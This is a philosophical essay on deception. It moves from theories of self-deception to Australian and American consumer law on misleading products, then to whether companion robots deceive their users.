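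Philosophers call such accounts deflationary because they require less of the self-deceiver than the traditional view does. Wehofsits defends one and says most authors now do. In her version, a wish, a need or a fear must cause the distortion, usually without the person being clearly aware of it. Someone who misreads the evidence because he is tired has made an ordinary error rather than deceived himself.

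Krstić thinks that Sid, as Mele describes him, has made an ordinary error too. He relies on Austin's distinction between accidents and mistakes, and on Mele's reply to an example from Robert Audi. In the example, a man who wants to believe a claim talks only to people who accept it. One of them, Eva, happens to have a good argument for it and convinces him, though the claim is false. Mele denies that this is self-deception, because the man met Eva by accident. So Mele excludes accidents, but according to Krstić he cannot exclude mistakes. Sid's belief is not an accident, since his desire produced it, but he mistook it for a true belief, like the man who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

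Even if Sid's bias is only a mistake, it is a different kind of mistake from thinking that Sydney is the capital of Australia. An atlas would correct that error, whereas Sid would treat each new refusal as further encouragement. His errors also all go in the same direction, which we can predict from what he wants. Mistakes were not counted as deception because they leave the false belief unexplained or make it a coincidence, but a desire that regularly biases his reading of the evidence explains a good deal.

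Krstić keeps most of Mele's account and adds a requirement about function. In his 2025 version, a person deceives himself when a desire, emotion, interest or unconscious strategy leads him to behave in a certain way, the function of that behaviour in the context is to mislead, and he is misled about the matter in question as a result. Sid's wish leads him to explain away Roz's refusals, the function of explaining them away is to mislead, and as a result he believes that she loves him.

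Sid may notice that he feels better when he thinks this way, just as the Venetian women noticed that people admired them, but he doesn't notice that he feels better because he is misleading himself. Neither paradox arises, since he has no deceptive plan to know about.

### Does self-deception have to be deception?

A defender of Mele can refuse the demand for a function by arguing that perhaps self-deception isn't literally a kind of deception, and that a theory should be judged by whether it explains people like Sid. Wehofsits similarly reserves "deception of others" for intentional cases and says we should separate the concept of self-deception from it.

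Krstić replies that this begs the question and that anyone who denies that self-deception is deception has the burden of proof. He compares the deflationary account to the phlogiston theory, which explained a lot by supposing that burning things release a substance, but was false.

Neither part of this reply is very strong. Phlogiston failed because of what chemists found when they studied burning, whereas the deflationary account conflicts only with a definition of deception. The burden of proof could also fall on either side. A teacher normally knows what she teaches, but a self-taught pianist didn't already know how to play. Nobody concludes that she isn't really self-taught, or that no teacher needs to know her subject. Similarly, the word "self-deception" may be a poor guide to what Sid has in common with a swindler.

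Krstić himself warns against relying on words in this way. He accepts that in conversation we can rightly say Mele "deceived" his son about the keys, but says such usage can't settle a philosophical point. If he is right, our saying that Sid "deceived himself" can't settle one either, and we need some other reason to group Sid with the swindler and the snake.

The best reason to group these cases together would be that the same kind of explanation applies to all of them. The functional theory claims this, so its advantage over Mele's account depends on whether Sid's reasoning has the function of misleading. Krstić says it is fairly uncontroversial that rationalisations are designed to mislead. Mele's supporters would dispute this, since they think Sid's reasoning misleads him only as a side effect of what he wants.

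### How one could tell

Mele suggests testing whether someone is deceiving himself by asking what his "impartial cognitive peers" would believe. These are people as intelligent and well educated as he is, who look at the same evidence but have no stake in the answer. If most of them would say that Roz isn't interested, Sid's belief is suspect.

Krstić objects that peers can be wrong. Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician, discovered that doctors could greatly reduce deaths from childbed fever by disinfecting their hands. Other doctors, who had the established theories on their side, ridiculed him. They would have judged him self-deceived, although he was right.

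He proposes comparing Sid with himself instead, by asking whether Sid is reasoning as he normally does. The cartoon character Johnny Bravo takes every rejection as flirting because he is convinced he is irresistible. On this test Johnny isn't deceiving himself, since he always reasons from that false premise. Sid presumably is, because he would see at once that Roz wasn't interested if another man told him the story.

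The comparison is a sensible way to detect the influence of a desire, but it doesn't show that the function of Sid's reasoning is to mislead him. Mele's account also predicts that Sid will reason badly about Roz and well about other people's romances, so evidence of this pattern can't favour either account.

In one of Krstić's own examples, Dario, like most people in his imaginary world, jumps to conclusions about other people's behaviour. If he did so now, he would wrongly conclude that his partner was having an affair. But he badly wants her to be faithful, so this time he reasons correctly and concludes that she is. Krstić counts Dario as a self-deceiver because his wish changed how he reasons and he doesn't know it. Dario may be wrong about his own motives, but his reasoning led him to the truth about his partner, so it seems odd to say that its function was to mislead.

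The firefly gets her meal only because her flash is false, but Sid's comfort comes from thinking that Roz loves him, and he would be at least as comfortable if she did. The function of his habit might therefore be to produce pleasant beliefs, which are sometimes true. Krstić says much the same about rival theories on which biased thinking serves to reduce anxiety or restore consistency. If that is its function, on his view, it misleads only by mistake. He needs some reason to describe Sid's rationalising differently.

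He could reply that when the evidence is as clear as Roz makes it, only a false belief can comfort Sid, so in such situations the habit comforts by misleading. This reply is reasonable, but it would apply equally to the bias Mele describes. The two accounts would then be much more similar than they look, and Krstić does say that a deflationary account could easily become a functional one.

Knowing why suitors came to overestimate their chances would settle more than comparing Sid's reasoning on different days. Robert Trivers argues that self-deception evolved because people who believe their own falsehoods give fewer signs of lying. If men tend to see encouragement where there is none because suitors who overestimated their chances courted more convincingly than realistic ones, then misleading themselves would be part of the tendency's function. One could begin to test this by comparing how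 well hopeful and realistic suitors do, and whether any advantage the hopeful ones have disappears when they learn the truth.

Such a history would be harder to find for beliefs that bring no comfort. Krstić describes a jealous wife, Zelda, who keeps finding new "evidence" that her husband is unfaithful, though none of it is real and the belief makes her miserable. He argues that self-deception need not benefit anyone, and that a harmful trait can persist because something else makes up for the harm. Some goats, for example, go rigid when startled, and farmers keep them because they can't jump fences. But in that case the harmful trait is itself the reason farmers keep the goats. To say the same of Zelda's jealousy, one would have to find what has kept people reasoning as she does and show that it depended on their being wrong.

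## Look-alike furniture and lifelike robots: made things that mislead

Sid's own wishes misled him about Roz. When a product misleads shoppers, other people have designed it and gained from its sale, and a court may have to decide whether they are liable for a mistake they never meant anyone to make. Australian judges faced this question in a dispute about lounge suites, and writers on robot ethics have since raised a similar one about machines with friendly faces.

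### The two lounge suites

In the late 1970s, the Australian company Puxu sold a range of lounge furniture named "Contour". Puxu advertised the range widely and its design was distinctive, but the company had not registered the design. In 1978 a competitor, Parkdale Custom Built Furniture, brought out a range called "Rawhide" that looked almost identical. Case Judgments' summary of the litigation, *Parkdale Custom Built Furniture Pty Ltd v Puxu Pty Ltd (1982)*, describes Rawhide as cheaper and of lower quality.

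Parkdale sewed a label with its own name and the name of the range into the front of each piece. The label was about six centimetres square, but anyone could tuck it under the upholstery or cut it off. Some customers mistook Rawhide furniture for Contour, often because a retailer had removed the label or told them something misleading.

Puxu sued under section 52 of the Trade Practices Act 1974, which prohibited corporations from engaging, in trade or commerce, in conduct that was "misleading or deceptive" or was likely to mislead or deceive. The trial judge found no evidence that Parkdale had meant to mislead anyone, and thought its labels distinguished the two ranges well enough. The Full Federal Court disagreed because it thought such a close resemblance could deceive people whatever the labels said. In 1982 the High Court, Australia's highest court, reversed that decision by three to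 one.

Parkdale had been honest and it won, but it did not win because it had been honest.

### Why honesty was no defence

Section 52 did not mention intention. *Misleading or deceptive conduct cases* (Clarke, 2019) quotes Chief Justice Gibbs, who complained in the Puxu case that the section's words "misleading or deceptive" were "on any view tautologous". Gibbs took "mislead" and "deceive" to share the meaning of leading someone into error. If "deceptive" had stood alone, he said, it would have been unclear whether the word implied some craftiness. But "misleading" has no such implication, so he didn't have to answer that question.

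He concluded that a corporation could breach the section even if it had acted honestly and taken reasonable care. Because the section also covered conduct only "likely" to mislead, Puxu didn't strictly have to prove that anyone had made a mistake.

The High Court of Australia repeated in *Google v ACCC* (2013) that a corporation acting reasonably and honestly could breach section 52. Some advertisements beside Google's search results were misleading, but Google won because users would understand that the advertisers had written them and that Google was only passing them on. Ruth's friend might have protected himself in the same way, by saying that somebody at work thought the neighbour was at the theatre and that he couldn't vouch for it. Ruth would then have had less reason to blame him for her mistake.

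### Why a labelled copy was lawful

The Federal Court of Australia's *Spanline Weatherstrong Building Systems Pty Ltd v Tabellz Pty Ltd* (2013), a later judgment about look-alike steel roofing, sets out the majority's reasoning in Puxu. Those judges accepted that the chairs were virtually identical and that a buyer could easily mistake Parkdale's for Puxu's. But they had to consider everything Parkdale had done, including sewing in the labels. Justice Brennan said that making and selling an identical suite was not enough to break the law, and that the only further evidence, the label, tended to correct any confusion.

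The judges also considered what a sensible buyer would do. A three-piece suite cost about $1,500, and Justice Mason thought that a person who was spending that much and particularly wanted a Contour suite could reasonably be expected to look for a label or ask a salesman. Making people wonder whether the two ranges came from the same maker was not enough to count as misleading them. If a retailer cut off the label, the retailer, not Parkdale, misled the customer.

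A policy about competition lay behind this reasoning. Puxu had no registered design, so other companies were free to copy its furniture. If section 52 had prohibited the resemblance no matter how clearly Parkdale labelled its chairs, it would have given Puxu a monopoly that Puxu had not obtained under design law.

The court therefore gave considerable weight to whether the buyer had been careful, but none to whether the seller had. Gibbs thought that because the section placed a heavy burden on honest companies, Parliament could not have meant it to benefit people who didn't look after their own interests.

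A later case about a coffee plunger shows how much depended on the label. Bodum had sold its Chambord plunger since the 1950s, and almost thirty years of advertising had made its shape familiar to Australians. A company called DKSH sold one that looked practically the same. Its box was labelled "Euroline", but the only mark on the plunger itself was "Pyrex" on the glass. According to evidence before the Federal Court of Australia, shops often took plungers out of their boxes, partly so that customers could see how they would look at home. The word "Euroline" could then be partly or wholly out of sight.

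In 2011, a majority of the Full Federal Court decided that DKSH had broken the law. DKSH could easily have put its name prominently on the plunger or the box. Justice Buchanan dissented because he thought the trial judge had been entitled to find the box distinctive enough. The judges disagreed about what a shopper would notice, and neither side's answer depended on whether DKSH was honest.

The label also protected Parkdale only against Puxu's particular complaint. In the Federal Court of Australia's *King Furniture Australia v Dare Gallery* (2007), Justice Buchanan pointed out that the Puxu case was about who had made the furniture, not its quality. Dare Gallery had advertised that a rival's sofa wasn't Australian-made, although the rival made many of its sofas in Sydney. It argued that customers would learn the truth in the showroom before spending any money. Buchanan rejected this because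 an advertisement can mislead a person when she hears it, even if someone corrects her later. This matches ordinary usage. If Ruth's neighbour had telephoned an hour later to say that he was at home, he would still have deceived her for an hour.

Intention can still be evidence in these cases. In 2025 the High Court decided a dispute between Bed Bath 'N' Table, a chain of homeware shops, and a competitor that had started using the name "House B&B". Gadens' *Battle of the brands* reports that the competitor engaged in misleading conduct even though it did not infringe a trade mark. According to a note by the law firm Pearce IP, the ruling means that copying parts of a well-known brand to take some of its customers can support a finding of misleading conduct. This is sensible, because a trader who copies for that reason probably knows what customers notice.

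### The present Australian law and the American one

In 2011, section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law replaced section 52, with nearly the same wording, but it applies to any "person" in trade or commerce as well as to corporations. Pearce (2023) argues in *The target audience test for misleading or deceptive conduct in Australian law* that after five decades it is still unclear how courts should assess conduct aimed at a large audience. They might imagine one representative member of the audience or consider the effect on its ordinary and reasonable members.

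These tests can produce different results. If one in ten reasonable shoppers would take an unlabelled plunger for a Bodum, a single representative shopper would presumably not be misled. But the Federal Court said in the roofing case that misleading a "not insignificant number" of reasonable people was enough, and one in ten might well qualify.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, enforces a ban on "deceptive" practices. It explained the word in a Policy Statement on Deception, which a brief by the Department of Justice dates to 14 October 1983. The FTC will find deception if a business makes a representation, leaves something out or engages in a practice that meets these conditions:

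- It is likely to mislead consumers.
- It would mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the practice targets a particular group, the FTC considers what is reasonable for a member of that group.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

None of these conditions concerns what the business intended. The materiality requirement, which has no explicit counterpart in section 18, excludes trivial falsehoods. If a furniture shop's advertisement misstates the year the company was founded, readers will form a false belief, but most will still buy the same sofa.

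American regulators had already applied the word to furniture. The FTC's *Guides for the Household Furniture Industry* (1973) warned that deception "may result from the appearance alone", as with veneer or plastic made to look like wood. The remedy was again to tell the customer, so a plastic table could look like oak if the table or an attached tag made clear that it wasn't.

### The tramway directors

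The older law of deceit is much closer to the traditional definition of deceiving. Its leading case is *Derry v Peek*, decided by the House of Lords in 1889. A tramway company in Plymouth issued a prospectus saying it had the right to run its trams by steam, but it needed the consent of the Board of Trade, which the directors assumed was a formality. Sir Henry Peek bought shares on the strength of the prospectus. The Board refused its consent for most of the line, the company failed, and Peek sued the directors.

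He lost, because the directors had honestly believed what they said. Lord Herschell explained that a claimant in deceit must prove that the defendant made a false statement knowingly, without believing it, or recklessly, not caring whether it was true. He regarded recklessness as one way of not believing a statement, since someone indifferent to its truth has no real belief in it. Ordinary carelessness was not enough, so a director who believed the prospectus on poor grounds had not committed deceit.

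This is close to Carson's definition of deceiving, and it would acquit both Mele and the acupuncturist. Herschell added that the motive doesn't matter. Someone who knowingly makes a false statement to get another person to act on it is liable even if he never meant to cheat or injure them.

| Rule | State of mind required | Must anyone actually be misled? |
|---|---|---|
| Deceit, after *Derry v Peek* | Knowing that the statement is false, or not believing it, or not caring | Yes, and the claimant must have relied on it and lost by it |
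| Australian Consumer Law, section 18 | None | No, if the conduct is likely to mislead |
| FTC policy statement of 1983 | None | No, if the practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material |

### Why a legislator might leave out intention

The most obvious reason is to protect buyers. A customer who wanted a Contour suite and took home a Rawhide one has the wrong furniture whether or not anyone at Parkdale planned it. If customers like her had to prove intent, most would get no remedy. An injunction against further sales also protects future customers, who need that protection just as much when the company is honest.

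Intention is also hard to prove. Puxu could show a court the two chairs side by side, but it could hardly show what Parkdale's designers were thinking. In a company, one person may design the chair, another write the advertisement and a third decide where the label goes, and perhaps none of them knows enough to have intended the result. A law that required intention would therefore miss many products that mislead large numbers of people.

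Third, if honesty were a complete defence, companies would have some reason not to find out how customers understood their products, because a company that never asks can sincerely say that it didn't know. The manufacturer can also usually prevent the mistake more cheaply than its customers can. Sewing a name into a chair costs very little, whereas without the name every customer would have to investigate who made it.

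One can object that it is unfair to hold an honest and careful company liable. The objection is weaker if the consequences are limited. A court can order a company that breaches section 18 to stop or to pay compensation, but it can't impose a civil penalty for that breach alone. People who merely help with a breach are also liable only if they do so knowingly. In *Yorke v Lucas* (1985), an agent's company in good faith passed on false sales figures from the seller of a business to its buyers. The High Court held that the agent himself was not liable for his company's breach, because he didn't know that the figures were false.

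### Whether these laws define deception

The Australian statute does not settle whether people can deceive without intending to, because it combines "misleading" with "deceptive", and Gibbs found it unnecessary to decide what "deceptive" would have meant by itself. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Misleading or deceptive conduct* tells businesses that they "can mislead and deceive, without intending to", but the regulator is explaining that combined wording. Someone who thinks deceiving requires an intention can still say that honest companies breach the section by misleading.

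The American law is better evidence because it uses "deceptive" without "misleading" beside it. For decades, American lawyers have called practices deceptive without proving that anyone meant to deceive, so at least some competent speakers find this use natural. But they apply the adjective to a practice, and such adjectives are often used more loosely than the verb. We can call a calm sea deceptive without thinking that it literally deceived the sailors.

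Both laws also differ from deceiving in ways unrelated to intention. Deceiving someone requires that they form a false belief, but a company can break either law before anybody has formed one. Deceiving also doesn't require affecting what someone buys, since a man who falsely persuades his neighbour that he once met the Queen has deceived her even if she buys nothing as a result. These rules seem designed to determine when a court or regulator should intervene. A legislator can have good reasons to prohibit conduct that isn't deceiving, just as a speed limit applies to drivers who aren't driving dangerously.

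By the same reasoning, *Derry v Peek* doesn't prove the traditional definition. The case set the conditions for a claim of fraud, and the judges had reason to make them strict because fraud is a serious accusation.

The legal cases are more informative about the proposal that deceiving depends on fault, and neither body of law follows it. The proposal implies that a careless misleader deceives and a careful one does not. Under *Derry v Peek*, however, the careless director did not commit deceit, and under section 52 even a careful company could engage in misleading or deceptive conduct.

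Parliament responded to the careless director with the Directors Liability Act of 1890, which made directors liable for untrue statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds for believing them. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords accepted that a person could also be liable for a careless statement to someone who relied on his skill. English lawyers call this negligent misstatement rather than deceit. That fits Colgrove's view that we can blame the acupuncturist for carelessness without calling her a deceiver.

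Courts can comment on the fault of someone who has broken a law even when the law doesn't require fault for a violation. In a case about mislabelled textiles quoted in an FTC document, the importer had apparently not broken the law intentionally, but the decision described it as not "blameless" because it had its own labelling duties.

### A robot with a friendly face

A companion robot for older people might have large eyes, turn its head towards whoever is speaking and say in a warm voice that it missed them. Its owner, Margaret, comes to believe that it is fond of her. As far as anyone knows, the robot has no feelings. Its designers may not have meant to give her that belief, and may only have wanted to make a machine that people would enjoy.

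In *We Need to Talk about Deception in Social Robotics!* (2021), Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey argue that robots can deceive people without anyone intending it. They propose focusing on the person deceived instead of looking for a deceiver. If a robot's appearance and behaviour lead Margaret to think that it has feelings, or that it can do more than it can, she has a false belief whatever its makers intended. They support their argument with examples of unintended deception among people and animals.

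The argument is convincing if "deceive" means "mislead", but it shows only that someone was misled. If we consider only the victim, we can't distinguish Margaret from the driver who saw water on the road, or from a child who decides that the vacuum cleaner is angry with him. So the argument doesn't satisfy the Error Condition. The Sharkeys could add a condition from biology, since the animals they mention do more than cause errors at random.

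They may not need one for their practical purposes. They hold that deception in social robotics is wrong when it harms individuals or society, for instance when a family leaves a vulnerable person in the care of a machine because it seems to understand her. They suggest preventing such harm through legislation and a framework for assessing robots in sensitive uses. This is close to how consumer law works, and it would work equally well if the statute said "misleading" instead of "deceptive".

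### Three ways for a robot to mislead

John Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, thinks that people criticise very different things under the name of robotic deception. He distinguishes them by what the false signal is about:

- **External state deception** concerns the world outside the robot, as when it gives someone false information about another person.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests that the robot has some capacity or inner state that it lacks, such as affection for Margaret.
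- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity or inner state that it does have. A robot might lower its eyes as if to give Margaret privacy while another camera went on recording.

Danaher regards the hidden kind as a form of betrayal and thinks it needs special safeguards. He argues that the superficial kind is best not thought of as deception. We judge what other people feel from how they behave, since we can't observe their feelings directly. If a robot consistently behaves as though it were fond of someone, he thinks we have the same sort of reason to accept that it is, and no right to insist on something more behind the behaviour.

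An obvious reply to Danaher is that we have more to go on than a robot's behaviour. We know that other people are built much as we are, and that a designer may have chosen a robot's smile because it looks like affection. A smile chosen for that reason is weaker evidence of affection than a human smile. Danaher's argument also works only if the robot behaves consistently. If the robot says it missed Margaret but treats every visitor the same way, she has a reason to doubt it.

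Rosero and colleagues (2024), in *Human Perceptions of Social Robot Deception Behaviors*, tested how people judge Danaher's three kinds of robot deception. They gave each of 498 participants one of three short stories. In the external story, a robot caring for a woman with Alzheimer's disease tells her that her dead husband will be home soon. In the hidden story, a robot cleaning a house films a visitor without her knowledge. In the superficial story, a robot moving furniture complains of pain that it doesn't feel, and a person asks for somebody else to take over. Participants rated how deceptive the behaviour was and how much they approved of it, and explained whether anything could justify it and whether anyone besides the robot was responsible.

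Participants rated the secret filming as the most deceptive and approved of it least. They found the false complaint of pain about as deceptive as the lie about the husband, but generally approved only of the lie. Many who read about the filming also blamed someone other than the robot, such as its makers or owner.

These results count against Danaher's view of superficial deception, at least as an account of how people use the word. If people thought that a robot's show of feeling wasn't deception, they should have rated it as much less deceptive than a plain lie. But the stories differ in more than the kind of deception. One robot comforts a widow and another spies on a guest, which could explain the differences in approval. The robot with the furniture also complains of pain, which is more like telling a lie than having a friendly face.

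The experiment also doesn't settle whether deceiving requires intention, because participants could suppose that somebody had programmed the robots to mislead. Researchers could test this by keeping the robot the same and changing only what its designers wanted. In one version, the designers would give it a sad expression so that people would pity it. In the other, the expression would be an accident of how the motors move its face. If participants found both equally deceptive, the Sharkeys could claim some support from ordinary usage.

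### Does a look designed to please have the function of misleading?

On the functional view, a chair or robot can deceive only if misleading people helps explain why it looks as it does, which usually depends on what its designer wanted. Parkdale wanted its chairs to sell, and the robot's designers wanted to please people. Neither aim in itself involves a false belief, so we have to find out whether the look was meant to achieve that aim by misleading people.

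The Rawhide chairs' resemblance to Contour could attract two kinds of buyers. Some might like the style and be glad to get it for less, knowing that Puxu hadn't made the chairs. Others might buy them because they thought Puxu had. If Parkdale was relying on the first group, the function of the look was to appeal to them, and any mistakes were a side effect. The label suggests that Parkdale was relying on the first group, since a company that depended on the mistake probably wouldn't sew its own name into the front of the chair. On the functional view, the chairs probably misled some people without deceiving anyone.

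That could change even if the chair and Parkdale's intentions stayed the same. Suppose that shops regularly hid the labels, that Rawhide therefore outsold Parkdale's other ranges, and that the managers kept making it because it sold well, without knowing why it did. After some years, the customers' mistake would help explain why Parkdale still made the chair. Its look would have acquired the function of misleading, much as Krstić thinks the use of belladonna did. Yet under the High Court's reasoning, the shops, not Parkdale, would be responsible for misleading the customers.

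The crucial question about the robot is whether people can enjoy it without being wrong about it. In *The March of the Robot Dogs*, Robert Sparrow (2002) argued that owners could benefit significantly from a robot pet only by deluding themselves about their relationship with it. If he is right, a robot pet designed to provide such comfort has the function of misleading people, even if its designers think only of comfort. But people enjoy puppets and cartoon animals without such delusion, and Margaret's grandson may enjoy the robot in the same way.

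One could test this by telling owners plainly that the robot feels nothing and seeing whether they still enjoy its company. The result would probably vary from person to person. The test would be hard to run on someone with dementia, who might forget the explanation within minutes. For the same reason, a label wouldn't protect her as it protected furniture buyers.

Which owners matter would then depend on why the company keeps the design. Suppose it tests several faces and chooses the one that gets people to talk to the robot longest. If that face does better because lonely owners think the robot loves them, their false belief explains why the company kept it, and the functional view counts the robot as deceptive. If it does better because people find it funny, Margaret's belief is a side effect and the robot only misleads her. The designers might see the same figures in both cases and not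 know whether their robot was deceptive.
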